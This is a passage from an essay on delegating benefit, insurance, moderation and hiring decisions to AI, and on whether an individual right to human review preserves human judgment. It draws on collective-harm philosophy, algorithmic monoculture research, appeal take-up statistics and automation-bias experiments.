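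Further delegation easily outweighs gains in take-up. If the offices went from delegating 90% of decisions to 95%, take-up would have to rise from 1% to 6.2% to keep the share of decisions that a person makes or reviews at 10.9%.

10.9% is not necessarily too little. Pollsters learn a good deal about a country from a few thousand people, and officials who read 90,000 files a year might learn plenty about how the benefit rules work. But those files all come from people who were unhappy with the result and confident enough to object. The office would learn far more about ordinary claims from a random sample of the same size. German tax law provides for random selection, but a right that depends on complaints cannot produce such a sample. The fifth premise should therefore refer to the kind of cases that humans judge as well as the number.

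### Kahn's railway

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn used the term "tyranny of small decisions" for a series of reasonable choices that add up to a result the people making them did not want. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, where he taught. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts, people drove, flew or took the bus when they could, the line did not earn enough to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959. The closure dismayed the travellers, who had each decided only how to make a particular trip, while the railway had to decide whether to run trains at all.

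Kahn thought that travellers had never faced the larger question in the market of how much they would have pledged each year to keep the service available. The website Living Economics concludes more generally that consumers make small decisions in markets and that only governments can offer voters big ones, though governments often fail to do so.

A claimant who gladly accepts a one-day decision from an AI model is like a traveller who flies to Ithaca on a clear day instead of taking the train. Nobody has asked the claimant whether the country should keep people who can assess claims. A right to human review is like a right to buy a train ticket in a snowstorm, which is valuable only while the railway is still running. Software makes human judgment look expensive by taking the simple claims and leaving humans the slow ones, much as planes and buses took the fair-weather passengers and left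 the train the difficult days.

Kahn's example does not show that closing the line was a bad outcome. If the people of Ithaca would not have pledged enough to cover the cost of the trains, closing it was sensible. Voters might likewise accept delegation to AI if they were asked to decide on all of it at once. But a government cannot infer that they have accepted it just because few of them ask for human review.

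### Whether any step makes the difference

An office that automates one more type of claim could reply that its own step does no harm. Derek Parfit examined this kind of reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five mistakes in moral mathematics. One mistake is to think that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that act matter. Another is to ignore effects because they are too small for anyone to notice.

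In Parfit's best-known case, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns the dial on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's dial once. Every victim still ends up in agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly, because he knows that his act belongs to a set of acts that together inflict great suffering.

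The case shows that steps can do harm together even if none does noticeable harm alone. Its verdict on the torturers is harder to apply to an office that automates a type of claim. The torturers achieve nothing except pain, whereas the office pays people sooner and may not know how many other offices are doing the same.

Philosophers disagree about whether some step in such a series must make a difference. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) begins with a factory owner who releases poison into a stream, killing a girl downstream who would otherwise have lived. In collective cases, the link between a single act and the harm is less clear. According to *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), Kagan divides these into triggering cases, in which a threshold exists but few acts cross it, and cases in which the difference each act makes is allegedly imperceptible.

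Buying a chicken is a triggering case. If a farm raises another hundred birds each time shops sell a hundred, a buyer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a hundred birds to suffer. The expected effect of her purchase is that one bird suffers, the same as if she had ordered it directly. Kagan argues that the imperceptible cases also involve triggers, because a victim who feels fine at the start and terrible at the end must at some point change his answer about how he feels.

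The philosopher Nefsky distinguishes two ways to solve the problem. One is to argue that a single act does, or might, make a difference. The other is to accept that it can't and look for a different reason to act. She objects to Kagan that "in agony" may have no sharp boundary, so there may be no single turn of the dial at which the morally important change occurs. On her later view, which Walsh discusses, a person can have a reason to act because her contribution to an outcome would not be superfluous, even if her act alone would not change the outcome. Walsh accepts that people can contribute in this way but thinks the duty to reduce collective harm falls on the collective. Katz also distinguishes contributing from making a difference, and argues that a purchase contributes causally to a harm that would have happened without it.

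Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, distinguishes periodic thresholds, which recur, from singular ones. Delegation seems to involve losses of both kinds. Staffing has periodic thresholds. Suppose a caseworker decides 2,000 claims a year and the office cuts a post each time it automates that many. Most delegated claims eliminate no post, but the average loss per claim is a two-thousandth of a post. The closure of a country's last training course for benefits assessors would be a singular threshold. One office's decision to stop sending trainees might cause the closure, and later decisions could then make no further difference.

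Caseworkers' knowledge of how the rules go wrong probably declines gradually. As they read fewer ordinary files, they notice fewer problems and notice them later, and no single file marks the point where the office stopped understanding its own rules.

Kagan's arithmetic gives some support to the individual right. If a reviewer can handle 1,000 contested cases a year, each request has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the office to keep another reviewer, so a single request makes some difference on average. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* disputes this sort of reply, which Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Parfit have also made. Slack can make the true chance much smaller than the average, for instance if a hiring freeze fixes the number of reviewers regardless of demand. Aylsworth and Pham likewise conclude that this threshold argument can't provide a fully general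 answer about collective action.

Even if the chance is exactly one in a thousand, the claimant has no personal reason to care about it, because she asks for review to get her money. Where decisive steps exist, nobody has standing to contest them. Closing a training course, for example, does not refuse anyone a benefit. A legislature could require notice before the last course closes. To limit the gradual loss, it would have to choose a line, as it does with speed limits, though no exact speed separates safe from dangerous driving.

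### When better tools make worse totals

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) makes the fifth premise easier to accept by proving that the total can get worse even when every choice is an improvement. In its model, firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm ranks candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than any recruiter, but every firm that uses it gets the same ranking.

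Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The algorithm ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and a recruiter does so 55% of the time. The figures below are illustrative and based on the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In this model, the more pairs of candidates a ranking puts in the wrong order, the less likely that ranking is.

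| Who ranks the candidates | Average value of first firm's hire | Average value of second firm's hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own recruiter | 61.0 | 61.0 | 121.9 |
| Only the first firm uses the algorithm | 62.7 | 60.4 | 123.0 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 60.7 | 60.7 | 121.4 |

(Totals may differ slightly because of rounding. "First" and "second" are names and do not indicate who hires first.)

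Two firms start with separate recruiters. One firm adopts the algorithm and gains. Its rival now does worse, so it adopts the algorithm too and recovers part of its loss. Neither wants to switch back, although both are worse off than when they started. Both firms lose because a shared ranking gives the best candidate only one chance. The algorithm ranks her last 14.3% of the time, and then both firms miss her. Two separate recruiters both miss her only 13.3% of the time, even though each is less accurate than the algorithm.

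The losses in such examples are often tiny. With three firms and four candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan find that each firm averages 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another of their examples, the loss is about 4%. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, everyone gains from sharing it. In one standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect, and in some others a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

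Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that the damage is limited (this is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the 2021 paper). When each firm chooses the ranking that is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. This is because there are two possibilities for the candidate a firm would hire in the best arrangement. Either a rival has hired her, so her value still counts towards the total, or she is still available, and the firm could do about as well by switching to the ranking it would use in that arrangement. One of these cases must account for at least half the value. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that any ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The loss can be unlimited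 if there is no limit on how biased rankings can be.

A right to human review would not reveal this loss. A rejected candidate could have a recruiter reconsider her ranking, but the recruiter would find that it came from a method more accurate than his own. The harm arises because the other firm used the same list, and her file does not show that.

But human judgment matters in the theorem only as a source of independence. Two firms using different algorithms of equal quality would do just as well as two recruiters. The theorem therefore supports the argument's general point that improvements can add up to a decline, but it does not show that humans have to do the judging.

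### Exclusion by every gatekeeper at once

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman describe another harm that arises only from many decisions together. They argue that an employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason, such as the colour of her shoelaces, does not usually wrong her by being arbitrary. Other employers have other quirks, and one of them may hire her. But if every employer uses the same screening tool, one quirk can exclude her from the whole sector. If ten employers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on a single result from a tool with the same error rate, the chance is one in five.

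Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that this calculation leaves out the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people remain without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. With a shared algorithm, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second. Sharing an algorithm changes who is left out, but it may not make a particular social group more likely to be excluded, since people can miss out under separate algorithms without ranking last on any of them.

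This is a good reply where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to college admissions and, roughly, to lending, but they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. It also doesn't fit a benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies, because a fault in a shared model then reduces the number of people who receive the benefit instead of passing the money to another claimant. An individual right helps people who are wrongly refused, since each can ask for a human who may not share the model's fault. But it takes someone who can compare ten separate refusals to discover that they have one cause.

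Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may stop people learning. They model this as a repeated choice between two options of unknown quality, with each person picking the one that has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop choosing it, and its record never improves. Groups that keep separate records each have their own chance of avoiding this mistake, so over a long enough period they are together more likely to identify the better option than one group with a shared record. Similarly, lenders using a model that rejects everyone with a gap in employment would never learn which of them would have repaid.

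This point partly favours the right to review. When a loan officer reverses a refusal, the bank makes a loan that the model would not have made, and the outcome of that loan is new evidence. Hedden and Raghavan note that a little randomness, or a few people who do not follow the recommendations, can be enough to prevent the failure. Even if few people use the right, it might therefore help a bank learn more than its effect on the share of cases that humans judge would suggest, if the bank follows the reversed cases and feeds the results back into the model.

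### If every machine decision is better

The most serious challenge to the fifth premise comes from people who doubt there is a loss to prevent. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq proposes replacing the right with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. He says the tool must at least meet common industry standards and not rely on flawed training data, but he leaves open exactly what due process, privacy and equality require of it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, endorses the article in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He adds that if machines do better on the relevant measures, there is at least an initial case against a right to a worse human decision. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision instead.

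If each decision is better, all of them together would seem to be better too. Suppose that caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% of 10 million valid claims a year and a model would wrongly refuse 5%. Delegating the decisions to the model would then prevent 300,000 wrongful refusals a year, a large benefit to people who need the money.

However, reasoning from each decision to the total requires two further assumptions. One is that the quality of a decision does not depend on how other people make theirs. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result shows that this assumption can fail, and it can also fail for benefits. Suppose everyone who is wrongly refused applies again. If a different caseworker reads each new claim and the caseworkers' errors are independent, only 64,000 people remain wrongly refused. If the model repeats its answer, all 500,000 do.

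This comparison is too favorable to the caseworkers because, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, people also make correlated errors, such as underrating job candidates who speak with a foreign accent. If half of the caseworkers' errors came from a shared misconception, about 417,000 people would remain wrongly refused after the second attempt, not far below the model's figure. A working right to human review would also correct many of the model's errors. The first assumption can fail, but a good model with a good appeal process may still do better than the caseworkers.

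The other assumption, that a decision has no value beyond its result, is wrong because deciding claims also keeps caseworkers skilled and, as in the imagined country, shows them where the rules work badly. A comparison of error rates leaves out these benefits, so the office could lose them all while its error rate fell every year.

Huq recognises some of these effects. He notes that a machine needs a fully specified goal, whereas human decision-makers can leave the aims of a law partly open and let them develop from case to case. He thinks this could justify keeping human decisions in particular places, but not everywhere, because other institutions might do the same work. That seems right, since a research unit that studied random files could detect much of what the caseworkers noticed. But the office has to set up the unit while it still employs people who know what to look for.

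Technical remedies for monoculture face a similar difficulty. Hedden and Raghavan show in simulations that one algorithm combining many independent assessments can outperform the separate assessors. But they concede that combining the views of many hiring managers would mean asking each manager for an opinion, which might defeat the purpose of building the algorithm. Part of the gain depends on people continuing to do the work the algorithm was supposed to take over.

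The inference is therefore invalid, though the total could still be better in practice. How much a society should sacrifice to keep the by-products of human judgment depends on how large the gain in accuracy is and how hard the lost capacity would be to rebuild. For software that corrects addresses, it should sacrifice almost nothing.

### Effects beyond the single case

Defenders of the right can instead attack the fourth premise by arguing that individual claims limit delegation indirectly, for example by raising its cost. Huq describes the right as friction on the state, since automated power costs a government more to use if it must provide humans on request. Suppose a human decision costs €20, a machine decision costs almost nothing, and a review, which takes a human twice as long as an ordinary decision, costs €40. At 1% take-up, review adds €0.40 to the average machine decision. At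 10% it adds €4. It would cancel the saving only at 50%. With these numbers, the added cost would rarely change a manager's mind, and a manager who did want to reduce it could make reviews quicker and more superficial.

Complaints can also set precedents, as a refused borrower's complaint did in the SCHUFA case, and they can alert regulators to a fault that affects thousands of people who never complained. These effects are the best evidence that the third premise is too strong, because they show that one reviewed decision can change many others. But these effects, like the corrections that platforms must make, usually begin with a wrong or unlawful decision.

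Huq doubts more generally that individual rights can shift power between institutions and the public. He takes decades of procedural rights for criminal defendants in the United States to suggest that a state constrained in one way tends to find another way to act. He thinks expecting scattered individuals to use such a right for effective collective action requires "heroic assumptions". He also objects to making systemic aims depend on the "happenstance" of who chooses to press a claim. Huq opposes the right for other reasons, but these points are an important concession to the thesis.

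A court could still use a single complaint to protect the reviewer pool. It might hold that nobody can meaningfully review a benefits claim unless she regularly decides such claims without the machine's answer. Every office would then have to keep some people practiced at doing so, and a case-by-case right would have produced a rule about the system. But the number of people protected would still depend on how many claims were contested. Deciding all 10 million claims by hand would take 5,000 caseworkers at 2,000 claims each, while reviewing the 90,000 contested claims would take about 90 reviewers.

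## Records of how often people contest decisions

In the example of 10 million benefit decisions, claimants contested 1% of those the offices delegated to AI. That figure is hard to check against Article 22 of the GDPR because companies do not have to report how many people ask for human intervention, and no European court or regulator appears to publish a regular count of Article 22 cases. The nearest substitute is *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), by Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, which draws on more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents. That is very few for four years and some 450 million people, but it leaves out everyone who settled the matter with the company, as Marta would if she phoned her bank and a loan officer corrected the mistake.

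Better records exist for some similar rights. Social media users in the EU can contest the removal of a post, American patients can appeal an insurer's refusal to pay, and British claimants can appeal a decision on a disability benefit. Software makes most of the first decisions on TikTok and Facebook, so their figures are direct evidence about automated decisions. The insurance and benefit figures are indirect evidence, because American insurers do not report how many refusals came from software, and officials decided the British claims.

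### Social media users in the EU

The Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform for free, and the platform must not decide the complaint by software alone. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. People who reported illegal content can use both routes if the platform rejects their report.

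*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers the 630 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms entered in the Commission's public database for the second half of 2025. TikTok processed 91% of its decisions fully automatically. Social Media Today reports that software made 94.1% of TikTok's removals without human review in the first half of 2026, and that TikTok's EU moderation staff fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) attributes 19.3 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025 to automation. The automated share varied widely by type of case, from over 99% of spam removals to only 11% of removals for violence and incitement.

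The complaint figures come from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a compilation of the platforms' own filings on a personal website. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and reversed itself, at least in part, in 46.2% of them. It gave two totals for the number of decisions it made. Its transparency report lists 259 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but it entered only 169 million in the database. Users therefore contested about 6% to 9% of its decisions, depending on which total is used.

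The uncertainty is much greater for Snapchat. Its users made 130,767 complaints and won 11.8% of them. The complaints amount to 0.7% of the 19.8 million actions in Snapchat's report, or 5.3% of the roughly 2.4 million in the database, although both totals should cover the same six months. A regulator that set Snapchat a target of 3% take-up could not tell whether the company had met it.

Together, the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in that half-year and reversed the original decision in 39.1% of cases, with rates from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the retailer SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose how it decided them. Dividing the 45.3 million complaints by the 630 million decisions in the database gives a take-up rate of about 7%. This estimate is rough because the complaints include those against online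 shops and the database omits many decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the total over a longer period at 165 million appeals, of which platforms granted 30%.

Very few users go on to an out-of-court body. They took 14,989 disputes to these bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints they had lost inside the platforms. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes these bodies decided, but this is a poor measure of how often the platforms were wrong. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that one body, Appeals Centre Europe, issued over 7,000 default decisions because it could not review the content. Users won 59% of the 3,000 cases it could review. According to the Commission, users won 52% of closed disputes over Facebook, Instagram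 and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

### Insurers and benefits offices

The best record of every step from decision to reversal comes from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's Medicare insurance. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer decides before treatment whether to pay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the American health policy research organisation KFF, mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but federal data do not show how often.

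Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them, wholly or in part. Patients appealed 11.5% of the refusals, or about 470,000, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. About 3.6 million refusals stood because nobody appealed, 40 times the roughly 90,000 that stood after a failed appeal. Appeals amounted to 0.9% of all decisions, close to the 1% in the benefits example.

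People appeal far less often in the insurance plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, than in Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million refused claims for care within the insurers' own networks and at least 262,982 appeals, a rate of 0.3%. KFF says that insurers upheld 66% of the refusals on appeal, although its published counts give 63%. Appeals may be rarer partly because these claims are for treatment the patient has already had. Someone waiting for chemotherapy has a much stronger reason to appeal than someone whose clinic has a billing dispute.

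By 2018, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had made more than 3 million decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Ministers told Parliament that claimants had appealed about 9% of all these decisions and overturned about 4%. Claimants won about seven in ten of the appeals that reached a hearing. The total includes decisions that gave claimants everything they asked for, so disappointed claimants must have appealed at a rate higher than 9%.

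| Decisions | Period | Number open to contest | Number contested | Take-up | Reversed when contested | Who decided first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok moderation, EU | July–December 2025 | 169–259 million | 15.4 million | 6–9% | 46.2% | Software in about 91% of cases |
| Medicare Advantage refusals | 2024 | 4.1 million | About 470,000 | 11.5% | 80.7% | Unknown mix of staff and software |
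| Traditional Medicare refusals | Fiscal year 2022 | 72,029 | About 4,600 | 6.4% | 28.7% | Unknown mix |
| HealthCare.gov refusals, in network | 2024 | About 85 million | At least 262,982 | 0.3% | 34–37% | Unknown mix |
| UK Personal Independence Payment | 2013–2018 | Over 3 million, including awards | About 9% | About 9% | About 70% at hearings | Officials |

### Where people drop out

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) says that before a grievance becomes a dispute, a person must recognise that something has harmed her (naming), hold someone responsible for it (blaming) and ask them for a remedy (claiming). It illustrates naming with shipyard workers who installed insulation and expected to have trouble breathing after ten years of the work. Asbestosis became a disease for which people could claim compensation only when the workers stopped taking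 this trouble for granted.

Naming is difficult when people do not know that a person or a system has made a decision about them. A refused patient usually gets a letter, but a job applicant whom software ranks 400th may hear nothing and will probably assume that other applicants were better.

Someone who knows about a decision may still not know that a machine made it. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their statements of reasons as fully automated, although Meta reports extensive automation elsewhere. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual and reported making them on the day the content appeared, a combination they consider implausible. A user who believes that an employee has already read her post has little reason to ask for human review.

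To blame someone for a decision, people need some idea of its grounds. In the Austrian credit case, CK had to go to court to obtain them. Even the government learns little about why insurers refuse claims under HealthCare.gov plans. Of the reasons insurers report, 36% are "other" and 25% are administrative problems. Only 5% are lack of medical necessity, the ground on which a doctor's second opinion would help most.

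To contest a decision, people also have to know that they can. In KFF's 2023 survey of insured adults, 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Among people with marketplace plans, only 34% knew they had this right. Appeals Centre Europe thinks that awareness of the right to out-of-court review depends on how prominently each platform points users to it, which gives platforms much of the control over publicity for challenges to their own decisions.

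People who want to contest a decision must find the time to do it. Herd and Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning costs (finding out what one is entitled to and how to get it), compliance costs (forms, documents, travel and waiting) and psychological costs such as stress and stigma. They argue that governments sometimes impose these burdens on purpose, to limit a programme without openly cutting it. The same analysis applies to private insurers. A patient recovering from surgery may have to obtain her records, find out which rule the insurer applied and wait on the phone while worrying about the bill. These burdens are hardest on people who are ill, poor or short of time, who may also have the most to lose from a wrong refusal.

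Filing is easier on a platform than with an insurer, but an easy form can leave out information a reviewer needs. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta has not given users a compliant way to challenge moderation decisions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission was concerned that the appeal forms did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence. Easy filing also brings in weak complaints. YouTube suspended users 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025 for manifestly unfounded complaints, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

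Dispute bodies outside the platforms turn away many cases without considering them on the merits. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside the scope of the law. Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which just over 3,300 were within its remit.

Even people who win may not get what they wanted, because platforms do not have to follow the out-of-court bodies' decisions. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for one of these bodies, User Rights, report that people who complained to it finally got what they wanted in 69% of disputes with TikTok and in fewer than 7% of disputes with Meta's platforms.

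### Do most people simply accept the decision?

Low take-up may instead mean that most people are content with the decision, or at least accept that it was right. This is plausible for content moderation. Spam made up 46% of Facebook's removals in the first half of 2025, and a spammer who loses a post will probably just post again. Many HealthCare.gov refusals may also leave the patient no worse off. Insurers' administrative reasons for refusal include duplicate claims and missing information, and a clinic can sometimes get paid by submitting a new claim, while the old one still counts as a refusal in the statistics.

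The high reversal rates count against this explanation, but people who appeal are a selected group who may have stronger cases, better documents or more determined doctors than those who don't. If every Medicare Advantage refusal that nobody appealed was correct, insurers wrongly refused about 380,000 requests in 2024, or 9% of refusals. If the patients who didn't appeal had equally strong cases, the number was 3.3 million, or 81%. We can't determine from the reversal rate alone where the true number falls in that range.

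If patients with the strongest cases appeal first, the reversal rate should fall as more people appeal. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that patients appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers still reversed more than eight in ten appeals every year. This suggests many good cases remained among the refusals that nobody contested, though the insurers' rules and the mix of patients also changed in that period.

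Comparisons between groups are less clear. In traditional Medicare, patients appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals, but they appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9%. This is what would happen if patients selected only their stronger cases when they appealed less often. But among the Medicare Advantage insurers that KFF compares, the Kaiser Foundation Health Plan had both the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6%, and the lowest reversal rate, at 51.0%. If its patients had appealed only their strongest cases, they should have won more often than patients of the other insurers.

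A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was wrong given what the decision-maker knew. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the patient or doctor later supplied. In that case the appeal was useful, but a caseworker could have obtained the document sooner by phoning to ask for it.

TikTok's figures show how hard it is to turn reversals into an error rate. TikTok reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6%, meaning that 2.4% of the content it flagged did not break the rules. At that rate, all 259 million actions would include 6.2 million mistakes. But TikTok reversed 7.1 million decisions on complaint in the same period. Taken literally, these figures would mean that users contested every mistake and won some cases they should have lost. More likely, TikTok underestimates its errors or the figures measure different things, since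 complaints can also concern content that TikTok left up. Even so, 7.1 million is less than 3% of 259 million, so the figures are compatible with the view that most users who did not complain had no good case.

A low number of challenges can be very misleading, because people with a good case may not contest a decision. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to calculate welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across fortnights, a method that had no legal basis. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had used it to recover about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. Members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals had rejected the method as early as 2017, but the department did not appeal against those rulings and kept using it. Most of the people who paid had no practical way to know that the method was unlawful. The individual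 right to contest a decision did eventually matter, because in 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato.

When people don't contest decisions about spam or duplicate bills, it is therefore probably often because they are content with them. That is probably a much less common reason when a refusal deprives someone of treatment or income.

### What raises take-up

The best experiments on information and advice concern people claiming benefits, who face many of the same obstacles as people contesting decisions. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), studied about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who got no intervention enrolled, compared with 11% of those told they were probably eligible and 18% of those who were also offered help with the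 application. But the people who enrolled in response were on average healthier and less poor than those who enrolled without prompting, so increasing take-up does not necessarily reach the people who most need help.

Legal help may increase filing more than it improves people's chances of winning. For *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak randomly assigned offers of representation by Harvard law students to people in disputes over unemployment benefits. They could not detect that the offers improved claimants' chances of winning, and the offers delayed their cases. However, these claimants had already contacted a legal aid office, and some of those without an offer found representation elsewhere.

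Organisations can also file on behalf of others. Courthouse News reports that civil society groups submitted large batches of complaints to Appeals Centre Europe about racist and antisemitic content that platforms had left online. Such filings can cover cases that no single user would bother to contest, but somebody has to notice the pattern first.

Removing steps seems to have the largest effect, although the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. In 2013 Britain began requiring most benefit claimants to ask the department to reconsider before they could appeal. Social security appeals fell from about 507,000 in 2012–13 to about 112,000 in 2014–15. Reconsideration settled some of these disputes, and the department was also making fewer decisions on incapacity benefits, so the extra step does not explain the whole fall. But some claimants with good cases very likely gave up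 when the department refused them a second time.

Automatic review avoids this loss. A Medicare Advantage insurer that rejects an appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer whether or not the patient asks. Patients with HealthCare.gov plans must request an outside review themselves, and KFF found that in 2024 they did so for about 4% of the appeals they had lost. A legislature could apply the Medicare Advantage rule one stage earlier by requiring a human to review every refusal by software, so that nobody would need to know about the right, find the time or fill in a form.

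Such a rule would be expensive and would still cover only refusals. If people had reviewed every Medicare Advantage refusal in 2024, they would have handled almost nine times as many cases as patients appealed. The rule would not have covered the other 48.7 million requests, which insurers approved in full. If software had made all the first decisions, people would have judged 7.7% of requests.

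## Experiments and workplace studies of human reviewers

Even if the law required a human to review every refusal made by a machine, the value of the review would depend on how well the reviewer could judge the case. Reviewers usually see the machine's answer before forming their own, and they may have decided few such cases without it. Researchers have tested how well people judge under these conditions and have begun to study whether people who work this way for months can still judge cases without the machine.

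### Judging with the answer on the screen

Automation bias, the over-reliance that the AI Act warns overseers about, can lead people to accept a machine's wrong answer or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 aviation study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Psychologists understand the bias mainly in terms of where people direct their attention, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Tiredness, workload, training, screen design and whether the person must answer for the result can all affect it.

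The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending, and earned more if they chose well. Some decided alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which model they had, and warned those using the generic model that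 relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair model and the generic model equally often. Without a model, they had tended to prefer women to men. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they preferred men when they used the generic one. The fair model did not remove their nationality bias.

However, even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance to take a machine's advice as algorithm aversion. But a recommendation that changes a few choices in every hundred can still reverse the overall pattern, which nobody sees while choosing between two people.

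Adding sums for a few euros is very different from doing a real job, and because everyone in the generic group received the warning, the experiment cannot show whether it helped. Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that reviewers in real offices might do no better. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

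*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger deference. Americans recruited online had four minutes to pick three of five job candidates for an interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended both White candidates and neither non-White candidate, and fell to 9% when it did the reverse. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

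Most of the 528 participants whose data Wilson and colleagues could use were not recruiters, and the researchers discarded about a third of the trials, partly because of an error in some of the recommendations. The experiment does show how easily a recommendation settles a close case, where no single file would reveal the bias. It does not show that people would accept a bad candidate on a machine's word, because using the AI to choose among four equally good candidates does not lower the quality of the shortlist.

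A rejected applicant who obtains a human review has little chance of proving that the reviewer merely deferred to the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, because psychologists need many decisions to detect it. An expert could check time stamps to see whether a reviewer spent eight seconds on each file, but the employer holds those records. The reviewer's decision also cannot always be compared with a correct answer, because providers, employers and courts can define a fair selection differently. On preventing the bias, Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that companies will treat Article 14's awareness requirement as a duty to include a notice.

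### When a second judgment helps

Overruling an AI helps only if the reviewer knows when to do it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

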